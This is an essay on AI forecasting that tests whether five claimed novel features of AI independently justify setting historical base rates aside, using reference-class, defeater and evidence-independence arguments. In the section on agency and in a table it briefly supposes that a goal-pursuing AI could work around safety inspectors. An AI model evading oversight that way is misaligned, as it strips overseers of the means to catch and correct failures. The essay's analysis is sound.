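# Are the claimed novel features of AI independent reasons to distrust base rates?

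## Base rates, inside-view arguments and the five claims about AI

People often forecast by looking at how similar things turned out before. New technologies have mostly taken decades to spread, and rich economies have mostly grown by a few percent a year. A forecaster who relies on that record will expect AI to bring large changes at a pace people can keep up with. Other forecasters expect AI to break with the record, and they usually give a list of reasons: AI can do the inventing itself, improve itself, run in any number of copies, act on its own, and work in ways nobody understands. These five reasons make a stronger case than one only if they are separate claims, rather than one claim about how capable AI will become, put in five ways.

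A *reference class is* the set of past cases that a forecaster chooses as comparable to the one at hand. A *base rate* is how often an outcome has occurred in those cases. A forecaster who relies on the base rate takes the *outside view*, while one who reasons from the causes and details of the case itself takes the *inside view*.

### The curriculum team

The standard illustration is a story that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo published in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). A forum post, *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, reprints the passage. In 1976 Kahneman was on a team writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year of work, he asked everyone to write down how many more months a complete draft would take. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months.

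He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how other teams that had built a curriculum from nothing had fared from the same stage onwards. The expert said that about 40% of them had given up, and could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. The expert rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on regardless and finished about eight years later.

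*Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman's later retelling, adds that the expert's own estimate was among the optimistic ones. The expert knew the history of the other teams but had not connected it with his forecast. Kahneman explains that the estimates were so far off because the team had extrapolated from its first chapters, which were the easy ones, written when enthusiasm was highest. Nobody could have foreseen the particular divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucracies that delayed the project, but other teams had run into similar troubles, so their completion times already included such delays.

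In the outside view as Kahneman describes it, forecasters start from the base rate and adjust it for what they know about the case. If all you know about a woman is that she lives in New York, your best guess at her height is the city's average for women. If you then learn that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team, you raise the guess. Kahneman writes that the accuracy of the expert's forecast in his story was "surely a fluke", and that the general argument holds only if the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly. For AI, nearly all the disagreement is about whether that condition is met.

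### Where the outside view has earned trust

Large building projects are the best case for using base rates. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reports that the costs of transport projects exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads, and that forecasts did not improve over seventy years. Errors from bad data or crude models should scatter around zero and shrink as methods improve. These errors did neither, so Flyvbjerg blames optimism and deliberate understatement by people who wanted their projects approved.

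His remedy has three steps:

1. Find a class of past projects broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be truly comparable.
2. Work out how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
3. Place the new project in the distribution.

In 2004 the UK's Department for Transport and its Treasury decided to use the method for large transport projects, based on a study that Flyvbjerg had co-written. His overrun figures show how badly ordinary forecasts did, but they don't test the method itself, which had only just come into use.

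More direct evidence comes from small experiments, and even a prominent critic accepts it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, describes some of them in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students said one day before the deadline, so they could have made an accurate forecast from their own experience.

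Essays, railways and curricula all have many similar predecessors. Flyvbjerg concedes that a good reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that a method based on precedent may miss unprecedented outcomes. He thinks the method will most help projects that are new to the people running them but use well-known technology. AI is close to the opposite case because the technology itself is new.

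### The dispute over choosing a reference class

Yudkowsky's objection starts from this difference. He compares successful uses of the outside view to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already yielded many, because the new case resembles the past cases as closely as they resemble each other. There is no such barrel for a technology twenty years off. There may be a hundred candidate reference classes, each with its own forecast, and he thinks picking one amounts to assuming the conclusion.

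His examples make the problem concrete. One commenter on the forum LessWrong had put the belief in a coming machine "Singularity" in the class of beliefs that a new world is about to arrive, with an alleged success rate of zero. The economist Robin Hanson used a different class, the great shifts in the speed of growth. By his reckoning the farming population doubled about every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15. From jumps of that size he extrapolated a next era in which the economy doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky adds that if he had to play, he would put self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human design, and conclude that anyone who expects business as usual will look absurdly cautious. He calls the whole exercise "reference class tennis". (Two of these three classes, it is worth noticing, predict upheaval. Taking the outside view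 is not the same as expecting things to stay normal.)

Hanson had answered an earlier version of the objection on a mailing list. Yudkowsky had written that there is "no outside view of when AI will arrive", because no past situation is similar enough. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) replied that the original paper does not require such close similarity, and warns that people nearly always think their own problem is unique. He proposed using as a reference class the past occasions when someone predicted an event and said that nothing else was like it. One could then count how often those events happened and how long they took. He argued that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement.

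That last step is less certain than it sounds. Hanson supports it with the success of simple linear models over human intuition, but those models do well where there are many scored cases to fit them to. Neither he nor Yudkowsky offered a scored set of twenty-year technology forecasts made by each method, and without one we can't tell how far the advantage carries over to such forecasts. Yudkowsky would drop analogies and reason from causes to "weak, vague predictions", but this has a similar weakness, because forecasters are about as free to choose which causes to emphasise as they are to choose among a hundred reference classes.

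Hanson made a better reply later, in the comments under Yudkowsky's post. He wrote that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that what matters is how well grounded the abstractions are. "Farming economy" and "self-improving" are both abstractions, and one can ask of either what it leaves out and how people who relied on it have fared. Hanson also didn't claim that his growth eras settled the matter. In *Parsing The Parable* he holds that inside and outside views typically deserve roughly comparable weight. This position seems more workable. It gives the base rates for AI some weight, though much less than the curriculum expert's had, and leaves the amount to be argued case by case.

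Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, proposed in 2021 that people stop saying "outside view" altogether. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* records his proposal and several other senses the terms have picked up. People had come to use the phrase for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, or distrusting an idea because it sounds weird. They then credited all of these with the good record of one method, forecasting from a reference class. That narrow meaning is the useful one here because, when someone says that AI is unlike earlier technologies, we can ask which past cases that removes from the class, which we couldn't do if the outside view were only a feeling that the future will be normal.

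### The five claims

A *novelty claim* is a claim that AI has a feature earlier technologies lacked, and that this is a reason to distrust a base rate. People repeatedly make five such claims.

*Automation of invention* means AI doing the research that produces new ideas and technologies. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the claim in 1965, when he called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make. The relevant base rate is steady economic growth, which continued at a few percent a year through the introduction of flight, nuclear power and the internet, while people still did the inventing. The claim is less hypothetical now than it was in 1965. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists AI-generated results that include faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and hundreds of mathematical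 manuscripts.

*Recursive improvement* means that AI helps make better AI, which then helps more. Yudkowsky, its best-known proponent, offers it as a counterargument to the low base rate of sudden jumps. Hanson defends that base rate. According to a summary of his views by the research group AI Impacts, he holds that innovation consists mostly of many small advances, with occasional larger ones.

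*Copyability* is the ability to run many instances of a trained system for little more than the cost of computing. Genewein and colleagues call it "lossless replication" and point out that a copy can include everything the original has learned. The claim is that AI therefore need not spread as slowly as past technologies, which had to wait for factories to build machines and for workers to learn to use them. In the same report, they estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. If that rate lasted, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten.

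*Agency* means pursuing a goal over many steps without being directed at each one. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has popularized this idea by calling AI an agent rather than a tool. The base rate here is that technologies become safer with use, as aircraft and steam boilers did. Unlike a faulty boiler, a system with a goal might work around the inspector.

*Opacity* is the inability of a system's makers to explain or predict its behaviour from its internal workings. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has described this lack of understanding as essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Opacity is also an argument against expecting AI to become safer with use, but it concerns a different step, which is learning from failures. Air travel became safer partly because investigators could trace a crash to a cracked part and have airlines replace it. If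 investigators can't find the cause of an AI failure, they learn much less from it about how to prevent the next one.

### Five witnesses and one newspaper

All five claims rely on the idea of *general cognitive capability*, the ability to do most kinds of intellectual work at or above human level. Genewein and colleagues set a similar threshold for artificial general intelligence, roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first system to reach this threshold will already be superhuman at many of those tasks, since current models are far better than people at some things and worse at others.

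If five neighbours tell you the bridge is closed, and each of them walked down to the river and saw the barrier, you can be nearly certain that it is. But if they all read it in the same newspaper, you have only one report. All five are wrong if the paper confused two bridges, and a sixth reader would add no evidence. A neighbour who read the paper and also noticed that there was no traffic on the bridge road adds some evidence, though less than one who walked to the river.

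The five novelty claims may all depend on the premise that AI will soon have general cognitive capability. A machine that could do most intellectual work could presumably do research, including research on AI, and could probably carry out a long task without supervision. Much of the list therefore follows for someone who already expects such a machine soon, but for someone who doubts it, the claims mostly repeat one disputed premise.

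Copyability and opacity fit the picture less neatly, because neither depends on what happens to capability from here. Any computer program is easy to copy, and nobody can fully explain how today's models work. But a million copies of a mediocre system would not do much to the economy's growth rate, and an opaque system that can do very little is mainly a nuisance. So a feature can be real, new and independent of general cognitive capability, and still give reason to distrust a base rate only if that capability is also present. A test of independence therefore has to cover both whether each feature exists and what each claim needs in order to matter. The arithmetic of dependent evidence can be applied only once both are settled.

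## Stating each claim and finding what it assumes

Before weighing the five claims, a forecaster needs a precise question to apply them to, such as "Will world output grow by more than 10% in any year before 2040?" This question specifies an outcome, a measure and a date. "Will AI transform the economy?" is too vague, because two people can agree on every fact and still answer it differently. The forecaster can then restate each novelty claim in the form "because AI has feature F, base rate B fails for outcome O."

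- Because AI can do research, the record of economies growing by a few percent a year fails for world output.
- Because AI can help make better AI, the rarity of sudden jumps in technology fails for AI's own abilities.
- Because a trained system can run in many copies, the record of technologies taking decades to spread fails for the spread of AI.
- Because AI can pursue goals without supervision, the record of technologies becoming safer with use fails for AI accidents.
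- Because nobody can trace why an AI system went wrong, the record of engineers learning from failures fails for those same accidents.

Rewriting the claims already shortens the list for most questions. Someone forecasting world output can't count opacity as a reason to expect faster growth without explaining how a system that nobody understands would speed it up. If anything, opacity gives firms a reason to adopt AI slowly. Agency can be linked to faster growth, since a system that needs directions at every step can't do a researcher's job. But that makes agency a requirement of automated research, so the first claim already includes it.

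### Setting a base rate aside

In *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, the philosopher John Pollock (2001) gives a simple case of how one belief can weaken the support for another. An object looks red to you, which is a reason to think it is red. Then you learn that a red lamp is shining on it. You lose that reason but don't gain one to think the object is some other colour, because red things also look red under a red lamp. Pollock calls what you learned an undercutting defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion itself, as when the object's owner tells you it is white.

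Reasons for distrusting base rates divide in much the same way. An *undercutting reason*, such as "No earlier technology could do research," is a reason to think that a base rate does not apply, but it leaves open what will happen instead. A *supporting reason* is a reason to expect one particular outcome. "A tenfold increase in research would double the growth rate" would be one, if somebody could show it.

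Pollock also gives a condition that an undercutting reason has to meet. When people reason from a base rate, they note that a case belongs to class F, that most members of F have property G, and that the case therefore probably has G too. Learning that the case also has feature H undercuts this only if H makes a difference to how common G is:

prob(G, given F and H) ≠ prob(G, given F)

AI could be the first technology with some feature, but the base rate would still apply if that feature had no effect on the outcome. Past cases can't show whether a truly new feature has an effect, so the forecaster has to argue for one from causes. A novelty claim therefore always includes some inside-view reasoning, even when the person making it only wants to set a precedent aside.

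After one strong undercutting reason, a second changes a forecast very little. Suppose a forecaster gives an outcome a 2% chance if the base rate applies and a 20% chance if it doesn't (both figures are invented). One feature makes her 90% sure that it doesn't apply, which raises her forecast by 16.2 percentage points, from 2% to 18.2%. She then learns of a second feature, unrelated to the first, that would by itself have made her equally sure. It raises her forecast by only 1.6 points, to 19.8%. More undercutting reasons could not raise it past 20%, the chance she gives the outcome if the base rate doesn't apply, so she would need a supporting reason to go higher.

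When an undercutting reason is weak, the next one can add more. If each feature made her only 30% sure, the first would add 5.4 points and the second 3.8. Pollock's view moved in this direction. He earlier held that a weak defeater leaves an argument untouched, but came to accept that it can reduce the strength of the conclusion, and that several defeaters can sometimes together defeat an argument that none could defeat alone.

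Most of the five claims contain both kinds of reason, and a forecaster should separate them before counting. If she has already set the growth record aside because AI will do research, the fact that AI can also be copied adds little as another reason to set it aside, but it may help her a good deal in estimating how fast growth would be. Opacity comes closest to a purely undercutting reason, because it makes the safety record of aircraft a poor guide to AI, yet AI accidents might still be rare.

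### Three meanings of "independent"

People who call two reasons independent may mean that the reasons work through different mechanisms, that either could hold without the other, or that they are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one does not change the probability of the other. Copyability and agency are independent in the first two senses, because copying a program and pursuing a goal are different mechanisms and a system could do either without the other. But a forecaster can give both reasons full weight only if they are conditionally independent.

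Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, explain why. Philosophers of science have long been impressed when different methods agree, as when a light microscope and an electron microscope show the same thing by unrelated physics. Most assumed that different mechanisms were enough to make such agreement strong evidence. Stegenga and Menon measure the weight of evidence by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. If two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, their ratios multiply, so ratios of 3 and 4 give a joint ratio of 12. Without conditional independence, the joint ratio could be almost anything.

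They illustrate this with a murder in which half the suspects come from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond, compared with 40% of the others, and the percentages for type A blood are the same. Each clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%, and multiplying the likelihood ratios would raise it to 69%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%. This happens even though the laboratory tests for hair and blood share no disputed assumption. Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived and don't claim that such reversals are common.

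Their historical cases show a simpler failure, in which several lines of evidence depend on one doubtful step. From the 1950s into the 1970s, biologists reported a structure inside bacteria that they called the mesosome. They saw it in several species, through both kinds of microscope and after several methods of fixing the cells. Most scientists now think it was an artifact, and Stegenga and Menon trace the agreement among the observations to a shared technique for preparing the samples. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty offered six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that turned one type of bacteria into another. Critics replied that all six depended on the same purification, which might have left protein behind, since the tests of the time could miss up to 5% protein. The critics were right that the evidence shared this step, but the conclusion was still true. A premise shared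 by all five novelty claims could also turn out to be correct.

Stegenga and Menon add that a shared assumption is a problem only if people have reason to doubt it. All optical microscopes depend on the theory of light, and nobody discounts them for that. So a forecaster should look for a *shared premise*, an assumption that several novelty claims all need in order to be reasons to distrust base rates, and then ask how disputed it is. All five claims assume that the supply of electricity will continue, which hardly matters. If they also assume that AI will soon do most intellectual work, that matters a great deal, because much of the forecasters' disagreement is about whether it will.

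Conditional independence is relative to a hypothesis, so two features might be independent evidence about accidents but dependent evidence about growth. Stegenga and Menon also doubt that experimenters can usually tell whether it holds. AI forecasters are in a worse position, because they have no table of suspects that gives the joint frequencies. They can still look for disputed premises that the claims share, though this is a cruder test.

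### Independent as a fact, dependent as a reason

AI Impacts' 2018 review of arguments for a sudden jump in AI progress, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, gives the example of a new audio player. A company that writes a good one can put it on millions of machines at little cost. Nobody revises a forecast of economic growth as a result, because on each machine the new player only replaces a slightly worse one. Audio players are as easy to copy as any AI system. Copying matters to the growth forecast only if the copies can do a researcher's work.

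An AI system can therefore be copied whether or not it has general cognitive capability, but whether this is a reason to distrust base rates depends on that capability. For each claim, the table below separates what the claim needs to be true from what it needs to be a reason to distrust base rates.

| Feature | Does the feature need general capability? | Does its force as a reason need it? |
|---|---|---|
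| Automation of invention | In part. Narrow systems can find new algorithms, but replacing researchers in most fields takes general capability. | Almost entirely. Otherwise people still have to do the remaining steps, and the pace of research depends on them. |
| Recursive improvement | No. A tool that speeds up programming already helps to make better AI. | Not quite. AI has to be very good at AI research, which is only one kind of intellectual work. |
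| Copyability | No. Anyone can copy a program. | For growth, yes. For the speed at which AI spreads, only in part. |
| Agency | Not in simple forms. A computer worm carries out its task unsupervised. | In part. Getting round an inspector takes skill, though perhaps in only one field. |
| Opacity | No. Present models are already opaque. | No, but people have to rely on AI for something dangerous. |

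These answers are judgments, and someone who knows more about a particular feature might change them. They support the conclusion that all five claims assume AI is capable of something important, which is weaker than saying that all five assume general cognitive capability. Automation of invention requires the most capability. Recursive improvement could begin earlier. AI Impacts notes that the feedback is usually expected to start once AI matches people at certain tasks, such as AI development, and that this may happen well before anyone recognises it as human-level in general. Opacity requires only a system good enough for a hospital or a power company to put in charge of something.

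The five claims are therefore partly dependent, and how much varies with the question. A forecaster who doubts that AI will do most intellectual work by 2040 can reject most of the argument from automated invention and still worry about opaque systems running a power grid. A forecaster who expects AI progress to stop tomorrow has to discount all five claims, though not equally, because companies would still put today's opaque models to new uses.

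### Earlier attempts to sort the arguments

AI Impacts began its review by defining a discontinuity as a single advance that pushed some measure of progress well above its past trend. It measured the size of each jump in years of earlier progress. Computer chess, for example, jumped by a bit over five years' worth in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seemed rare, with around five verified cases. AI Impacts then took eleven arguments that AGI (artificial general intelligence) would be an exception, gave the case for and against each, and for most listed what would make the argument convincing.

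Several of the eleven arguments overlap, and AI Impacts' groupings reduce them to eight. One argument starts from the fact that humans far outdo other apes after a short stretch of evolution, and another from the large gains in ability that seem to come with slightly bigger brains. AI Impacts treated these two together, partly because both fail if evolution was never selecting for the things humans now excel at. A third argument is that finding and training an AGI should take far more computing power than running one, so whoever succeeds will have the hardware to run enormous numbers of them. AI Impacts judged this a variant of the argument from mass deployment, which is the same as the copyability claim. It also classed the argument about the point at which machines begin to outcompete people as a special case of a more general argument about thresholds.

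On mass deployment, AI Impacts concluded that copying can amplify a jump but that it is hard to see how it could start one. If human-level software appeared today with nothing comparable before it, it would spread quickly and have abrupt effects, but its appearance would already have been a jump. If it had slightly worse predecessors, those would already be running in large numbers. AI Impacts reached the same relation that the table records for copyability by looking at what happens on each machine.

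AI Impacts answered the argument from recursive improvement by pointing out that feedback loops are common and rarely run fast enough or long enough to dominate events. That reply uses Pollock's condition. If many past cases had the feature and jumps were still rare among them, the feature makes little difference to the base rate. The strength of the reply depends on how closely AI research resembles the other loops, and AI Impacts accepted that quantitative models of this loop could change its view.

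The 2018 AI Impacts review found none of the eleven arguments convincing but left the question open. The "extremely low" base rate it assumed is open to dispute, because a commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* reported checking a sample of 50 technologies and finding large discontinuities in well over 5% of them. The bigger limitation is that a sudden jump is only one of the outcomes people care about. Copying might help the economy grow several times faster over a decade without causing a jump in any single year. AI Impacts makes a similar point about recursive improvement, which would not strictly be a discontinuity because each step would be only a little faster than the last. The review assessed arguments for a sudden jump, so a forecaster who cites it against fast growth is answering a different question.

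Even "a sudden jump" can mean two different outcomes, either of which could happen without the other. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguished them in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020). *Sudden emergence* means that AI systems remain mostly inconsequential until an extremely capable one appears. *Explosive aftermath* means that, once such a system exists, AI improves extremely quickly until it is far beyond human level.

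In an interview by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel said that the best-known writers on AI risk had discussed the aftermath at length but had mostly taken the sudden emergence for granted. He sketched an alternative called smooth expansion. Each year, AI systems do more human tasks, individual systems become more general, and they work for longer with less direction. By the time one system can do everything a person can, the world is already full of other powerful systems.

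Recursive improvement and copyability are reasons to expect fast progress once AI can do research, but they give much less reason to expect that ability to arrive all at once. Someone who offers them as evidence of sudden emergence needs another argument, perhaps that intelligence depends on a single insight that nobody has had yet. If AI's abilities grow smoothly, the premise that the novelty claims share becomes true gradually, and each claim starts to matter at a different time.

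Garfinkel also described the view of his colleague Eric Drexler, who thinks people may overestimate how large a role very general systems will play. It is often easier to build two specialised systems than one that does both jobs well, and economies tend to become more specialised as they grow. If Drexler is right, a large collection of narrow systems might together do most intellectual work, even though no single system could. Past growth would then be as doubtful a guide to future growth as if one general system did everything. The premise that matters for growth is therefore about what AI systems can do together, and stating it as a claim about one machine makes it look less likely than it is.

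### Whether one premise can dissolve every precedent

In a May 2026 forum post, *But AI is Different*, AgentMa (2026) takes the suspicion of a shared premise to its extreme, arguing that the case for catastrophic risk from AI depends on the single claim that AI is different. The post gives three examples of how people use this claim. They respond to the point that human societies have controlled coerced populations for millennia by saying that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. They respond to the point that neither humans nor chimpanzees single-mindedly maximise anything by saying that a sufficiently intelligent system would find ways to do so. And when AgentMa points out that no firm is firing its programmers to buy more computing power, they reply that a more advanced system would overcome whatever limits recursive improvement today.

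AgentMa calls the premise self-sealing and describes three moves that protect it. The first places superintelligence outside every possible reference class. The second assumes that enough intelligence can overcome any bottleneck. The third describes the future system so vaguely that it can differ from a precedent in whatever way the argument requires. AgentMa attributes the spread in well-informed people's estimates of the risk, from 0.01 to 0.5, to the premise rather than to any fact.

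The three examples do have the structure that AgentMa describes. The same reply, that a more capable system would overcome the obstacle, is used against all three precedents, so a forecaster who accepts it should count it only once. The charge that nothing could refute the premise holds only against someone who never says how capable the system will be, or when. A claim such as "able to do a month of a researcher's work unaided by 2030" can be refuted, unlike "able to overcome any obstacle". AgentMa's own evidence about programmers was about how firms behaved in the spring of 2026, and later hiring figures could count for or against the premise. Sceptics can also make testable predictions. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, includes some meant to show whether AI is behaving like an ordinary technology.

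The spread from 0.01 to 0.5 has another possible explanation. Setting a precedent aside undercuts it as evidence but doesn't supply a number to replace it. Two people can both reject every historical comparison and still give very different estimates, because they have different supporting reasons or hardly any. AgentMa offers no test to distinguish these explanations.

AgentMa's other argument is that people still can't agree on how much the internet added to GDP or what ended slavery, even with full archives, so they should expect to do worse at predicting an unprecedented system by reasoning alone. This is a fair warning about long chains of inside-view argument, but it also weakens the sceptic's use of history. The argument that AI won't change the growth rate because the internet didn't depends on knowing the internet's effect on growth, which is itself disputed.

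In a comment on the post, Vivek S accepts that the history of other technologies is a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy, but objects to using it to judge whether AI will automate all human intellectual work. Vivek S isn't persuaded by the fact that electricity, television and the telephone didn't do that, because AI has "a much clearer mechanism" for doing so. For questions such as whether people might lose control to powerful AI, Vivek S argues that nobody has a good alternative to conceptual reasoning, though everyone who uses it should expect to be confused.

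Vivek S seems right on the narrow point. Nobody ever had a plausible account of how a telephone would do an accountant's job, so the telephone's failure to do it tells us little about a system that already does parts of that job. The mechanism changes the probability, as Pollock's condition requires, but how much depends on how far the mechanism goes. A system that does parts of an accountant's job shows that those parts can be automated. To get from there to all intellectual work, Vivek S needs the same disputed premise about capability that AgentMa complained of. He defends that premise well against one kind of precedent, but doesn't add a separate reason to distrust base rates. Vivek S and AgentMa don't obviously disagree about how fast AI would spread, since both would start from the record of earlier technologies.

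## Checking whether each feature has a precedent

Pollock's condition can be checked against history. If earlier technologies had a feature and the base rate held anyway, the feature alone is weak evidence that the base rate will fail for AI. Suppose someone is undecided between two views: that any easily copied technology has an even chance of speeding up economic growth, and that copying makes no difference. Print, recorded music, film and software all arrived without a lasting change in growth. On the first view that would happen once in sixteen times, so the odds move to sixteen to one in favour of the second. (The four cases overlap, so the true odds are lower.)

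The check is reliable only to the extent that the precedent resembles AI. For each feature, a forecaster also has to ask how AI would need to differ from the old cases for them to stop being a useful guide.

### Copying, inventing and improving

Printing did break a trend, though a narrow one. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) reports that book output in Western Europe doubled about every 104 years before the press and every 43 years after it. Incomes in most of Europe hardly grew in the two centuries after the press.

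Software is even easier to copy, but people still have to learn to use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI. Because most used it rarely, it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Books and spreadsheets are useful only when people use them, so the number of people limits what the copies can do. AI would be new in this respect only if it could also do the work of the person using it.

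Automated invention has a precedent in farming. In *Hybrid Corn*, Zvi Griliches (1957) called hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing", because it was a way of breeding better corn for any given district rather than one better variety. Iowa's farmers planted hardly any hybrid seed in the mid-1930s, but by 1940 they planted it on about nine-tenths of their corn land. Alabama's farmers started roughly a decade later because breeders first had to develop varieties suited to the state. American corn yields had been flat since the 1860s, but by the early 1960s they had more than doubled. The national economy kept growing at its usual few percent, because corn was a small part of it and the method produced only new varieties of corn.

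Computers have helped with research in many more fields. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases that nobody could have checked by hand. But they had to devise the proof that reduced the problem to those cases. American productivity grew more slowly in the two decades after 1973 than in the two before, even as computers spread through laboratories. To go beyond these precedents, AI would have to do the rest of the researcher's job, including choosing what to try next, in enough subjects to affect most of the economy.

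Earlier technologies also helped to improve themselves. John Wilkinson's boring machine of 1775 cut cylinders accurate enough for James Watt's steam engine, and in 1776 one of the first Watt engines began blowing air into Wilkinson's blast furnace. Chip design is a closer parallel. Intel's engineers laid out the 2,300 transistors of its first microprocessor, in 1971, largely by hand. Apple's M1 chip of 2020 had 16 billion, and its engineers could design it only with software that ran on earlier chips. The number of transistors doubled about every two years for half a century, which is very fast, but the doublings did not speed up. Each one still depended on engineers, and the industry needed more of them each time. To break with this precedent, AI would have to take over enough of the work that people no longer limit the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI development already relies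 heavily on AI, and expect that share to rise gradually.

### Agency and opacity

The precedents for agency are less reassuring. The relevant base rate is that technologies become safer with use, and automated trading is the precedent that fits it best. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading probably played a part. As usual, the accident was followed by a fix. Narayanan and Kapoor note in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the crash led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far.

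Companies and animals also pursue goals without direction at each step, and their records are mixed. The English Crown chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade in spices. Parliament began trying to control the Company with an act in 1773, but by the early nineteenth century it had an army of around 200,000 men and ruled much of India. The Crown did not take over its territories until 1858. In 1935 officials in Queensland released cane toads, bred from about a hundred imported animals, to eat the beetles in sugar plantations. The toads had little effect on the beetles, and Australia now has about 200 million of them.

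These cases suggest that agency is not new, but they don't show that the safety record holds when agency is present. Anyone who cites them against the novelty claim is using a reference class in which control sometimes came very late or not at all. The comparisons are also imperfect, because a company acts through employees, who can refuse orders and go to prison, and a toad can't plan. AI would be new if it could plan as well as a company's managers without depending on people who might object.

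Drugs are the closest precedents for opacity. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't work out how it relieves pain until 1971. Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1957, and its maker withdrew it in 1961 after doctors connected it with birth defects. Researchers identified the protein it acts on about half a century later. In both cases people learned what the drug did by counting what happened to patients. This weakens the claim that engineers can't learn from failures they can't trace, since medicine has long done so.

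Counting works for aspirin because every tablet is the same and patients turn up one at a time. It works less well if the product changes every few months, or if its first serious failure is very large. Opacity has also slowed adoption in the past. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on simple statistical models decades old. They think safety is a major reason. One complex model that hospitals did adopt, a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, missed two-thirds of cases. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had been predicting sepsis partly from the treatment for sepsis. Investigators found that fault, so even a complex model is not always opaque.

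### How often technologies jump

Besides these separate cases, AI Impacts measured sudden jumps in general by how many years of progress at the earlier rate each was worth. If a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year, and five years later an invention takes it to 800, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point was clearly off it.

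Of the 38 trends that AI Impacts examined, 32% had at least one large, robust jump. Ten events caused all of these jumps, including the first nuclear weapon. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The bomb of 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The two AI trends in the set, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had no jump of even ten years' progress.

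Katja Grace of AI Impacts described the ten events in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), and some of her explanations bear on AI. She attributes the 1919 jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic to the range of aircraft. Planes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't shorten the crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping, and by then it was four times as fast as the best liner. So steady progress on two measures can produce a sudden jump on a third. She adds that anybody watching rockets improve in the 1950s could have predicted a similar jump when the first one crossed an ocean. An AI that slowly gets better at each part of a job could produce the same effect once it can do the last part, even without recursive improvement or copying.

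The 32% figure is too high for technologies in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to have jumped. Nuño Sempere, in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, tried to avoid this selection bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. Assuming that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, he got 4 in 50, which he rounded up to about 10%.

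The two investigations also differ in their evidence and in what they estimated. AI Impacts needed numerical data, while Sempere mostly read Wikipedia articles and used his judgment, and he suspects that his interest in jumps made him see too many. An AI Impacts researcher replied under his post that the group had started with everything anyone suggested, then narrowed it to serious candidates, then to those with measured jumps, and finally to those with large and robust jumps. The 32% was the share of serious candidates that reached the final group, whereas Sempere had estimated something closer to the share of all technologies that would become serious candidates. Eight technologies appeared in both investigations, and AI Impacts had found jumps in three of them. That is consistent with a rate of one third, but eight cases are so few that it is also consistent with quite different rates.

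The yearly rate of large, robust jumps depends on the starting date. AI Impacts found about 0.001 per trend per year, over histories that sometimes ran to thousands of years. Sempere got the same figure when he counted from the first mention of each technology. When he counted from 1750, or from the start of the technology if that was later, the average wait was 88 years, or roughly a 1% chance each year for a technology that jumps at all. The later start is the better one for AI. Combined with his 10% chance that a technology jumps at all, it implies about a 1.4% chance of a large, robust jump in any given fifteen years. For AI, Sempere then raised the 10% to 30% and the yearly 1% to 2%, by feel and partly because of the language model GPT-3. Those figures would make the chance nearly 8%. Most of that forecast comes from the adjustment, which the novelty claims would have to justify.

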